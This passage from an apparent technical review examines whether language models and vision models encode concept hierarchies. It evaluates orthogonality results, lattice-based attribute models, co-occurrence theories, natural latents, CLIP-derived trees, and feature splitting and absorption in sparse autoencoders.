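Still, near-orthogonality alone does not produce the relation between parent and child. In the six-token example, the relation holds for "lant" because a is one of the tokens that make up "blegg". If we wrongly treat token d as a kind of blegg, its vector is perpendicular to ℓ_blegg, but the cosine between ℓ_blegg and d − ℓ_blegg is −0.5. This need for shared tokens explains why Park and colleagues found cosines far from zero when they gave each concept a random parent. Their comparison shows that not everything is orthogonal to everything else, but nested word lists could still produce the result.

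Park and colleagues responded with the shuffled control, which confirmed part of the objection. When they used all the words, shuffled vectors gave the same near-zero cosines as real ones, and they showed that nesting alone can explain this. They also noted that the critics' plot of joy and sadness did not include a vector for joy. When they estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the spread expected by chance. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so these opposites do not satisfy the relation predicted for parent and child. Joy and sadness point in somewhat similar directions, as the theory would lead us to expect, because both are emotions and so share a component.

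### What the controls leave standing

The result for held-out words holds despite the objection. If we estimate a vector for "blegg" from a and b alone, its dot product with the held-out token c is zero, because c is unrelated to a and b. The same happens with Gemma's shuffled vectors. With the real vectors, held-out words score close to 1, so the words under most WordNet concepts share a direction that an arbitrary list of words lacks.

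The 70% result also holds up, but for much the same reason. The parent's sample leaves out some of the child's words. With shuffled vectors, these missing words have a dot product of about zero with the parent's vector, which pulls the cosine below zero. If we treat concept vectors as means, the cosine should be about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 when it has four times as many, close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues mention. With real vectors, the missing words have dot products similar to those of the other words, so the cosine doesn't drop in this way. The result is therefore closely related to the one for held-out words and is not strong separate evidence of a hierarchy.

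Neither result shows that the model separates mammals from other animals, because a random half of the animal words, treated as a subcategory of "animal", would probably produce both results. Animal words share a direction, so held-out words from that half would probably score close to 1, and random words from the rest of the vocabulary close to 0. The cosine between parent and "child minus parent" would probably also be close to 0. A better test, which a random half would fail, would estimate ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal from some of the animals and check whether it separates the remaining mammals from the remaining non-mammals.

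The whitening step is also disputed. Park and colleagues report that the orthogonality disappears without it. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared word vectors with people's ratings of 301 words on scales such as kind to cruel, and found that whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20%. They argue that overlaps between directions can carry meaning, in which case whitening removes some of what we want to measure. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found no meaningful features in an unembedding matrix that had not been whitened. It seems sensible to report results both with and without whitening, and to treat the control the same way each time.

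Even a pattern that passes these controls might not come from a mechanism for handling hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) reproduces the near-orthogonality from word co-occurrence alone.

### Concepts as combinations of attributes

Park and colleagues define a concept by the words that fall under it, and Sakata and colleagues look for a linear map from narrower concepts to broader ones. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead starts from attributes such as "has fur" and "lays eggs". It uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for deriving concepts from a table of objects and attributes. The method dates from the 1980s and, according to *Default reasoning over domains and concept hierarchies*, was inspired by the Port-Royal Logic. Here is a small table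 of this kind.

| | Gives milk | Breathes air | Lives in water | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cow | yes | yes | no | no |
| Robin | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shark | no | no | yes | no |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The objects are exactly those that have all the attributes, and the attributes are exactly those that all the objects have. For example, the dolphin and the cow, with "gives milk" and "breathes air", form a concept we might call "mammal". The dolphin, the cow and the robin, with "breathes air", form a broader concept. The is-a relation holds between the two because the first set of objects is contained in the second. All the formal concepts together form a lattice, meaning that any two have a unique broadest concept below both (their meet) and a unique narrowest concept above both (their join).

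The table also produces a concept containing the dolphin and the shark, defined by "lives in water". A lattice contains every grouping the attributes allow, including those an animal taxonomy leaves out, so finding the taxonomy's classes in the lattice would not show that the model organizes animals by taxonomy rather than by habitat.

To connect this with vectors, Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if

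v · d_m ≥ τ_m.

Each attribute divides the space into two halves, and a concept is the region where several of these halves overlap. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so narrower concepts lie inside broader ones.

Xiong proves that attributes encoded in this way always produce a lattice. This result is not evidence about language models, because the thresholds turn the vectors into a yes/no table, and every such table produces a lattice. Even random vectors with random directions would produce one. The evidence has to come from how well the table and the resulting is-a links match the real ones.

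The experiments covered WordNet's animals, plants, foods, events and cognition. The animal set had 7,342 concepts and 100 attributes. Xiong computed an activation vector for each concept from its names and estimated the attribute directions much as Park and colleagues did. The directions recovered attributes with an F1 of up to 83.2 (out of 100), compared with 45 to 50 for a random baseline. Scores for the two abstract domains, events and cognition, were lower, at 70 to 75.

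WordNet does not list attributes, so GPT-4o chose them and labeled which concepts have them. The 83.2 therefore measures agreement with another language model. GPT-4o may also have filled in the table partly from its knowledge of the taxonomy, for example by giving all mammals the attributes of a typical mammal. Information about the taxonomy would then reach the attribute directions through the labels. Predicting the is-a links from GPT-4o's table alone would provide a baseline for measuring how much the other model's activations add.

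To predict whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong first computes a profile π for each, which records how strongly its vector points along each attribute direction. He scales every profile to a length of 1 and then computes

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where both sums run over the attributes m, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The intention is to give most weight to the attributes that matter for B and ask whether A has them too.

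If we apply the formula as written, however, this weighting has little effect. A profile of length 1 with 100 attributes has entries of about ±0.1, for example 50 entries of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1. A concept with the same profile gets an inclusion score of 0.502, and one with the opposite profile gets 0.498. A well-chosen cut-off may still separate true pairs from false ones, but the score is hard to interpret as a degree of inclusion.

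Xiong's method reached its best F1 on is-a pairs, 77.1, for animals with a LLaMA model. Random baselines mostly scored near 50, though they ranged from 33 to 51 across models and domains. A stronger baseline that used the average vectors of groups of concepts reached 66.7 on the same animals, so the attribute directions added about 10 points. With the Mistral model on plants, Xiong's method had a lower F1 than this baseline (57.1 against 60.5) even though its precision and recall were both higher. The table may mix two ways of averaging F1, so small differences are not reliable.

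Xiong also looked at which words come closest to the meet and join of two concepts. For the join of a sparrow and a robin, the results include "avian" and "songbird", which are sensible broader terms. For the meet of a horse and a zebra, they include "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare". Xiong calls such results refined intersections, but nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so in an ontology of animals their meet is empty. The results look more like a list of similar words. The formula for the meet may be partly responsible. It takes the smaller of the two profile values for each attribute, which keeps what the concepts have in common, but by Xiong's definition a meet must have all the attributes of both.

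Rules such as "no bird is a mammal" are also hard to express in this geometry. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, as in the form that Xiong treats as standard, every combination of attributes is satisfied by some point in the space, including feathers and milk together. The regions for "bird" and "mammal" then always overlap. To express disjointness, a concept would also need attributes that its members must lack, but Xiong's regions are defined only by attributes that members must have.

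## Why training on plain statistics can produce a hierarchy

A language model learns from text alone, so any tree among its vectors must come from patterns in that text. Theorists can now explain fairly precisely how this happens in two simple cases, a small network that predicts the properties of things and word vectors computed from counts of which words appear together. If plain statistics are enough to produce a tree, finding one is weaker evidence of an ontology than it first seems.

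### Broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. Its input names an item, such as a canary, and its output predicts the item's properties. A single table of weights could compute anything this network can, but the hidden layer changes the order in which the network learns.

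Here is a variant of their example. A canary and a salmon can both move, and an oak and a rose both have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for analysing tables, breaks this table into distinctions between items and gives each one a strength s, called its singular value. The animal–plant distinction has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, while canary–salmon has a strength of 1. Saxe and colleagues show that the network learns a distinction in a time of about

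t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where τ sets the unit of time and ε is the small strength the distinction starts with. If ε is 0.001, the network learns animal–plant after 4.3τ and canary–salmon after 6.9τ. Without a hidden layer, the time is τ ln(s/ε), which gives 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so the broad distinction has no head start.

Between 4.3τ and 6.9τ, the network treats the two animals alike. It gives "can fly" a value of about 0.5 for the salmon, which is the average for the two animals, and later unlearns this error. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such temporary errors.

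Another dataset was generated from an evolutionary tree, in which properties pass down the branches and occasionally change. Broader distinctions are stronger in such data, and the network learns stronger distinctions first, so it learns the tree from broad to fine. Some other patterns of similarity make a middle or lower level the strongest, and the network then learns that level first. The same network learns a ring or a grid when the data have that structure, so it has no built-in preference for hierarchies.

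Some categories are too faint for the network to learn at all. For categories that do not overlap, Saxe and colleagues define coherence as

C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f),

where Kₒ items in the category share K_f features, out of Nₒ items and N_f features in total. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often those features occur inside the category than elsewhere. The network learns nothing of a category whose coherence is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, but one of 30 items that share 30 features has only 0.71. A class that experts define by a few rare traits could therefore leave no trace in this kind of network, even if the network learned the rest of the ontology.

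Language models are not linear, but they seem to learn in a similar order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that broader categories have larger singular values in a set of simple stories, and that models learn these categories faster. According to *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), GPT-2 distinguishes classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, before it learns how individual verbs behave. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) used an artificial language with four broad word categories, each split twice into narrower ones, and concluded that models generalise from the most abstract patterns.

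### From word counts to a tree

Saxe and colleagues gave their network each item's properties, whereas a language model has to pick them up from text. Nava and Wyart therefore start from co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i and P_j be the overall frequencies of the two words. The normalised co-occurrence is

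M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)).

This is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. It cannot exceed 2.

Earlier work showed that word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, approximately compresses the table M* by keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M* assigns a value to each word, and multiplying it by M* scales all the values by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector that word2vec keeps becomes one axis of the word vectors, and the words are more spread out along axes with larger eigenvalues.

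Nava and Wyart's main assumption is that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more:

M*_ij = f(number of links between i and j),

where f is positive and falls with distance. In English Wikipedia, the averages roughly follow 1.967e^(−1.235d) for words d links apart. On this curve, M* is 0.57 at one link, 0.17 at two and 0.05 at three. These values correspond to words appearing together about 1.8, 1.2 and 1.05 times as often as chance predicts. Individual pairs can differ from the average, and the theory first ignores these differences.

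Nava and Wyart use this assumption to prove two theorems about trees in which every concept above the bottom level has exactly two children. The first theorem is that the eigenvectors come in two types. Depth patterns give every word on a level the same value. Split patterns involve only the words below one concept, and give opposite values to its two branches. This follows from symmetry, since a word outside those branches is equally far from matching words in each, which makes their contributions cancel.

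The second theorem orders the patterns by eigenvalue. A depth pattern with positive values everywhere has the largest eigenvalue. Among the leading split patterns, those for taller subtrees have eigenvalues at least as large as those for shorter ones, so broad divisions come before fine ones. The same ordering holds when every concept has the same number of children and that number is three or more. For an irregular tree such as WordNet's, the theorems hold only approximately.

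### A worked example with seven words

In an example hierarchy, "organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal". If the association between two words is e^(−d), where d is the number of links between them, it is 1 for a word with itself, 0.368 at one link, 0.135 at two, 0.050 at three and 0.018 at four.

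For the bird–fish split, "bird" has the value 1, "fish" has −1 and every other word has 0. Multiplying by the table gives "bird" 1 − 0.135 = 0.865 and "fish" −0.865. Every other word is equally far from both, so its value stays at 0. The eigenvalue is therefore about 0.865, and by symmetry the flower–tree split has the same eigenvalue.

For the plant–animal split, give "plant" the value p, "flower" and "tree" the value q, and the animal side the same values with a minus sign. "Organism" gets 0. After multiplication, the new values are

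- plant: (1 − e⁻²)p + 2(e⁻¹ − e⁻³)q = 0.865p + 0.636q
- flower and tree: (e⁻¹ − e⁻³)p + (1 + e⁻² − 2e⁻⁴)q = 0.318p + 1.099q

For an eigenvector, these must equal λp and λq for the same number λ. This requires

λ² − 1.963λ + 0.748 = 0,

whose larger solution is about 1.45, with q = 0.91p. The broad split thus has a clearly larger eigenvalue than the splits below it (1.45 against 0.86), although the formula e^(−d) does not mention levels or broad and narrow concepts.

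One pattern, with an eigenvalue of about 2.05, comes before all of these. Its values are 1.00 for "organism", 0.97 for "plant" and "animal", and 0.62 for the four lowest words. Two-dimensional word vectors would therefore record depth and the plant–animal split, but could not distinguish a bird from a fish.

The example also shows how the theory deals with noise. Nava and Wyart bound how far random differences in co-occurrence can turn a pattern:

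sin θ ≤ (size of the noise) / (gap to the nearest other eigenvalue).

The plant–animal eigenvalue is 0.58 away from the nearest other eigenvalue, so noise of size 0.1 can rotate the plant–animal pattern by at most about 10 degrees. The bird–fish and flower–tree splits have equal eigenvalues, so even slight noise can mix them. We should therefore expect real vectors to show broad divisions more cleanly than fine ones.

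### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory on real word vectors, Nava and Wyart matched each of 11,735 words to one WordNet meaning and sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words each under each of 21 top concepts. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the leading k patterns predicted by the theory and the leading k patterns in the vectors. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions.

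The overlap was well above that of shuffled vectors, both for word2vec and for the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the small model in which Park and colleagues had found their geometry. It also exceeded a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors but shuffled their places in the tree. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law did not change this. Trees of seven words were available for 144 top concepts, and the overlap exceeded the stricter control for most of them.

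The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. Nava and Wyart obtained these activations by giving each model a single word, such as "Animal", which may not be how a model normally uses the concept. Still, the theory explains the vectors a model uses to score output words better than it explains the processing that leads up to them.

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test of whether a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, using artificial vectors computed from the fitted curve. The cosines were again close to zero, but not exactly zero. However, they calculated these vectors from WordNet's distances, so the tree was already built into them. The comparison shows that associations that fade with distance are enough to produce the pattern. The claim that ordinary text contains such associations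 depends on the Wikipedia averages.

### Whether a statistical origin counts against representation

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. They think it may be useful to the model but does not arise because it is useful. Their conclusion seems right, at least as a limit on what the geometry can prove. A trained word2vec model is a table of vectors and draws no inferences, so a pattern that also appears in word2vec cannot by itself show that a language model reasons with a taxonomy.

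But learning a structure from statistics does not prevent a network from using it. The philosophical conditions for representation discussed earlier mostly concern the information a state carries and what the system does with it, rather than how the state arose. Saxe and colleagues' network is a clear example, because its tree comes entirely from statistics and it uses the tree to generalise. If we teach it that item i has a new property, it extends this property to item j with strength

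hᵢ · hⱼ / ‖hᵢ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden activations for the two items. Suppose it learns something new about the canary. Before it can distinguish the canary from the salmon, it extends the property fully to the salmon. After training, it does so with a strength of only 0.27, and the strength for the oak is 0. If we removed the animal–plant distinction from the hidden layer, these predictions would change, so the network uses the distinction. It does not follow an ontology's rules, though, since no axiom says that a salmon inherits 27% of a canary's property.

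Calling what a model learns from text "surface correlation" can also be misleading. Word vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) deleted every count of one month appearing near another. The circle remained because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depend on the season and carry the same information. Numbers such as "one" and "two", which are not seasonal, could not restore the circle. The vectors reflect a common cause of many correlations, in this case the time of year. A taxonomy might affect text in a similar way. If so, the dolphin might keep its place in the tree even if every sentence containing both "dolphin" and "mammal" were deleted.

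The two readings are therefore compatible. There are limits to what we can conclude from geometry, but a network might still use it. Evidence that networks do so is mixed. When Sakata and colleagues changed the directions from which they had read broader concepts, the output changed relatively strongly in two Llama models but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. Geometry that looks equally orderly may thus matter more in one model than in another, although the directions they changed may not be the ones Qwen3 uses.

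### Where text and taxonomy disagree

As long as co-occurrence and the ontology agree, a network that tracks either one will look the same. Nava and Wyart's tests cannot separate these two possibilities, because their theory assumes that co-occurrence and the ontology agree on average. The most informative cases are those where the two disagree.

The animal ontology has no concept "fish" and places "shark" directly under "animal". If we add "cow" as a second mammal, the dolphin is two links from the cow and three from the shark. But dolphins probably appear near sharks in text more often than near cows. If a model extends a new fact about mammal bodies from cows to dolphins but not to sharks, then how often the animals' names appear together cannot explain its answer. If it extends the fact to sharks instead, it is probably following association or habitat.

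However, a tester should compare the model with more than the count for "dolphin" and "shark", because other words may carry the information, as with the months. For instance, dolphins and cows both appear with "calf" and "milk", so word2vec might already place dolphins partly with mammals. For a fairer comparison, we could train word2vec on the same text and test whether WordNet distance helps predict the language model's similarities after controlling for word2vec's. If it does, the model has picked up more than pairwise co-occurrence. That extra information would still come from the statistics of text, so the result would not show that the model has rules. That would require evidence of how the model uses the information.

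Distance also does not capture some parts of an ontology. "Dolphin" and "animal" are two links apart, and so are "bird" and "mammal". Nava and Wyart's theory gives both pairs the same association, although every dolphin is an animal and no bird is a mammal. Association is also symmetric, while an is-a link runs one way. The depth pattern may help show which concept is broader, but a model that reliably distinguishes is-a pairs from disjoint pairs must use more than the similarity of their vectors.

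Text can also pair a thing with one level of a taxonomy more often than another, even though the thing belongs equally to both levels in an ontology. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gave models examples of Italian categories and asked for the category's name. The models were better at naming one of 187 everyday categories, such as "fir", than one of 12 broad ones, such as "plant", although the second task had far fewer possible answers. The study suggests that the models may have seen the examples more often with the everyday name.

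### When two systems' concepts must be translatable

Another line of theory asks when two systems that predict the same things must have related concepts, however they learned them. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, each explain their observations with latents, which are variables that they do not observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, even though she does not know which latent he uses. The theorem involves three conditions:

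- Agreement: both agents assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that agent's latent.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine Alice's latent.

Given agreement and mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is also redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us almost no further information about a distant one.

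The proof has two directions. Any information that can be recovered from each observation alone is shared between them, and Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since conditioning on either makes the two observations independent. For Alice's latent to be contained in Bob's whichever he chooses, it must be recoverable from each observation alone.

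The result also holds approximately. If a variable Λ′ is recoverable from each of two observations up to an uncertainty of ε_red, and a latent Λ mediates between them with an error of ε_med, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H is the uncertainty left about Λ′ once we know Λ. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias. Each batch nearly always has the same median as the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias mediates perfectly, so it must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits.

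Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two detailed descriptions of the same animal, and either one is enough to tell whether it is a mammal. The category "mammal" is then redundant, but it does not mediate, because the descriptions also share the species. One direction of the theorem still implies that any latent that accounts for everything the descriptions share must determine whether the animal is a mammal.

This guarantee is weak because "determines" allows any function, however complicated. Even a network that only copied the first description would satisfy the theorem. Probes have the same problem, because the word "dolphin" already contains all the information needed to classify it. The theorem also doesn't show whether the network uses the concept.

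Wentworth and Lorell do not test their conditions in trained networks. They mention other evidence that networks converge on similar internal representations, but convergence does not show that a particular concept satisfies mediation or redundancy. The progress report *The Plan − 2025 Update* (John Wentworth, 2025) calls the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open" and says that natural latents do not answer it directly. To apply the theorem to "mammal", a researcher would have to choose two observations, show that each reveals the concept, and find a state in the network that makes them nearly independent. The last step is probably the hardest, because two descriptions of an animal usually share much more than the animal's place in a taxonomy.

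## Extracting a hierarchy without labels and comparing it with the ontology

Probes can find only the concepts that the tester supplies. Researchers can avoid this limit by first recovering groupings from the activations and then checking whether the groupings match the ontology. However, the extraction method may impose a hierarchy on a network that has none, or miss one that is there.

### Clustering a list of classes

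Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extracted class hierarchies from CLIP, a family of models that turn pictures and captions into vectors. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. The researchers started with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs: airplane, ship, car, truck, bird, cat, dog, deer, horse and frog. Their method has three steps:

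1. CLIP turns "a photo of a cat" and the nine matching phrases into vectors.
2. A clustering program merges the two closest groups, and repeats this until one group is left. Each merge creates a parent, whose vector is the average of the vectors below it.
3. ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, supplies candidate names for each parent. The program picks the name whose own CLIP vector is closest.

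To test a tree, they classified new photographs by starting at the top and moving to the closest child at every branch. With the largest CLIP model they tried, this gave the right class for 92% of photographs, compared with 95% when they matched each photograph directly to the ten class vectors. A weaker model reached only 46% when the phrases were bare class names, and one of the parents in its tree was "meat". Adding "a photo of a" to the phrases raised the same model's score to 67%, so the extracted tree depends on the prompt as well as the network.

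The 92% accuracy is weak evidence of a taxonomy. A clustering program returns a tree for any ten vectors, and Keser and colleagues chose their distance measure by its accuracy, without cross-validation. A useful control would be to shuffle the ten classes over the same tree and measure how far accuracy falls. The parents also need not be broader classes, because the candidate names come from several ConceptNet relations, including "part of" and "made of", so two animals could share the parent "indoor". The researchers accept this to stay close to what the model has learned.

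Keser and colleagues also compared CLIP with a given hierarchy. They took a tree of the ten classes from earlier work, named its parents with WordNet, and added those names to the phrases, as in "animal, pet, cat". Accuracy fell from 95% to 52%. CLIP mostly got classes with technical parents, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", wrong, which they interpret as a mismatch between the model and the ontology. But the odd wording alone may explain the errors, since few captions describe a frog as a non-mammalian vertebrate. Putting equally odd but irrelevant words in front of the class names would show how much of the drop comes from wording.

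### Inducing a logical theory

The rules that Ferreira and colleagues extracted from the train networks express definitions that combine several concepts, which a clustering tree cannot do. The tester still supplies the concepts, but not the relations between them. *Extracting Ontologies From Neural Networks* (Ferreira, 2022) describes the result as an ontology of the network's classification process.

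The technique is inductive logic programming. In its standard form, a program receives background facts B about a set of examples and searches for a theory T such that

- B ∪ T ⊨ e for every positive example e, and
- B ∪ T ⊭ e for every negative example e.

Here the positive examples are the inputs that the network assigns to the class. Suppose a network labels pictures of dolphins and cows as mammals, but not pictures of sharks and robins. If mapping networks can read "gives milk", "lives in water" and "has feathers", the program might induce the rule that whatever gives milk is a mammal. But if the pictures include no dolphins, it could equally induce that whatever has no feathers and does not live in water is a mammal. The induced theory depends on the examples, so a tester should include cases that distinguish between the plausible rules.

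An induced theory and an ontology can be worded differently and still agree, so they should be compared by what they imply. The tester can use a reasoning program to check whether the ontology implies each induced rule and whether the induced rules imply each of the ontology's axioms. For example, the induced rule for type B has an extra condition that excludes empty trains. This is a disagreement only if the ontology allows a passenger train or a long freight train to be empty.

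### Sparse autoencoders, splitting and absorption

Both of these methods need a list of concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

The directions d are the same for every input, while the numbers f vary. These numbers are usually zero or positive, and a common design keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to h. Each direction with its number is a feature, which researchers name by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

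If each concept had its own feature, an is-a link would show up in which features are active together. Every input that activates "dolphin" would also activate "mammal", but not the other way round. In practice, the limit on active features works against this. To see why, suppose a network represents a dolphin as m + d and a cow as m + c, where m, d and c are perpendicular directions for "mammal", "dolphin" and "cow". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work through an example of this form with pets, cats and dogs. What the SAE learns depends on how many features it can spend on these animals:

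- With one feature, the best direction is mostly m with a little of d and c. It responds to both animals, so it looks like a "mammal" feature.
- With two features, the best directions are m + d and m + c. They reproduce both animals perfectly, but no feature responds to both. This is called feature splitting.
- With three features, the SAE can learn m, d and c separately.

Even with three features, learning m, m + d and c gives a sparser solution. A cow activates two features, but a dolphin activates only m + d, which saves one active feature on every picture of a dolphin. The "mammal" feature then activates for cows but not for dolphins, which is called absorption.

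The network's vector for a dolphin still contains m, and a probe could find it, but a tester who relied on these features would conclude that the network does not treat dolphins as mammals. A missing is-a link between SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the link.

Absorption can also be partial. If a picture's vector is 3m + 2d, the SAE can encode it as 3 of m and 2 of d, or as 1 of m and 2 of (m + d). Both give the same vector using two features. With the second set of features, the "mammal" activation falls as the d component grows, and reaches zero at 3m + 3d.

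### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features and a way to measure each without a correct hierarchy to compare with.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another |
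| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of links in which the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the typical pictures of a parent's children are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
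| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the strength of the parent and that of its strongest child, when any child is active |

They trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,144 features, on image vectors from CLIP and two other models. One type has explicit parents and children. For the others, they placed one feature above a second if the first was active for at least 90% of the second's activity, then removed redundant links and some noisy features. The table shows the results for CLIP, with counts averaged over three training runs.

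| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at level 3 or deeper | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible groups, but inconsistent strengths of parent and child |
| Fixed groups | 974 | 3 | No real improvement on the standard type |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | More consistent activity, but near-random scores for abstractness |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | Children often active with their parents |
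| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 0 | Parents narrower than their children |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | No hierarchy |

The two nested types, called Matryoshka SAEs, learn to reconstruct their input under several limits on the number of features at once. With nested dictionaries, the first 96 features must reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own, then the first 288, and so on. With nested sparsity, the limits apply to the number of active features, starting at 64. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, so similar features are rarely active together.

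Absorption was the main failure. The nested types reduced complete absorption, but all types with a hierarchy still showed partial absorption. Parent and child strengths were positively correlated on average, but every type had many groups in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened.

Many of the lower levels of the deep hierarchy from nested sparsity may consist of near-duplicate features instead of finer classes. For about 1,700 of the hierarchy's 3,341 features, more than half of the pictures that activated either the feature or its closest sibling activated both.

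No single measure is enough to judge an extracted hierarchy. When Grandien and colleagues used a different rule to link features, matching pursuit did produce a hierarchy, and the parent was at least as strong as the child in 94% of cases where both were active. But the parent was active only 12% of the time when the child was, and the child was the more specific of the two in only 3% of links.

As a check, they applied the measures for single features and for structure to the classes of ImageNet, a photograph collection organised according to WordNet. The child was more specific than its parent in 94% of links. This offers limited reassurance, because a nonsense hierarchy would also do well. If we put dolphins, tractors and teapots under one parent, the parent's pictures will be less alike than those of any child. Measuring sibling similarity would expose that group, but probably not a group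 that puts dolphins with sharks as sea animals.

A child whose parent has been completely absorbed gets no link to it, so the missing link does not lower any score. Grandien and colleagues also count a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis, which makes "tennis" its parent. A hierarchy could therefore meet all seven requirements without being an is-a hierarchy.

### Do larger autoencoders recover the missing parents?

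Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that many faults of SAEs come from giving them too few features or letting too few be active at once. Their theory assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M. They prove that, under certain conditions, this set is unique in a fairly strong sense.

For example, suppose a network's vectors come from 10,000 directions, with at most 20 active at a time. Then no other set can manage with fewer than 20 per input. No other set of 10,000 can manage with 20. And any smaller set must use at least 40 directions for some inputs. The theorem needs three main conditions:

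- The sums are exact, with no leftover error.
- The directions are distinct enough that the vector determines which features are active and how strongly.
- The inputs are rich enough that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely.

An ontology violates the last condition, which would require some inputs that activate "dolphin" without "mammal" and others that activate "bird" and "mammal" together. The uniqueness theorem therefore does not cover ontologies, the case that matters most here.

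Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for hierarchies in which each parent has two children and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If such a family is common enough compared with everything the SAE has no room for, a well-trained SAE will have features that are active on nearly the right inputs for the parent and for each child. The result does not determine the exact directions or strengths of these features.

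The proof also relies on children sometimes being stronger than their parents. In the dolphin example, 3m + 4d equals 4(m + d) − m, and a feature cannot have a negative strength, so an SAE that had absorbed "mammal" into "dolphin" would make errors on such pictures. Absorption would cause no such errors if "mammal" were always at least as strong as "dolphin". The proof's assumption is therefore in some tension with Grandien and colleagues' requirement that parents should usually be stronger than their children.

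To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors that two large embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, produced for about 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a close match in every larger SAE. This counts against the view that larger SAEs simply replace broad features with narrow ones.

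However, the figures were lower for larger SAEs. With 32,768 features, 48.5% and 38.9% of directions had a match in both of the larger ones. When the researchers retrained the Gemini SAE of this size from a different random start, only 54.5% of its directions matched the original. Common features recurred more often than rare ones, so a rare ontology class is less likely than a common one to have a stable feature.

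They then looked for features that match known hierarchies:

- Word beginnings: 26 first letters and 216 two-letter beginnings.
- Geography: 6 continents and 87 countries.
- Species: 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families and 43 genera.

For each category, they chose the best single feature on half of the data and scored it by F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

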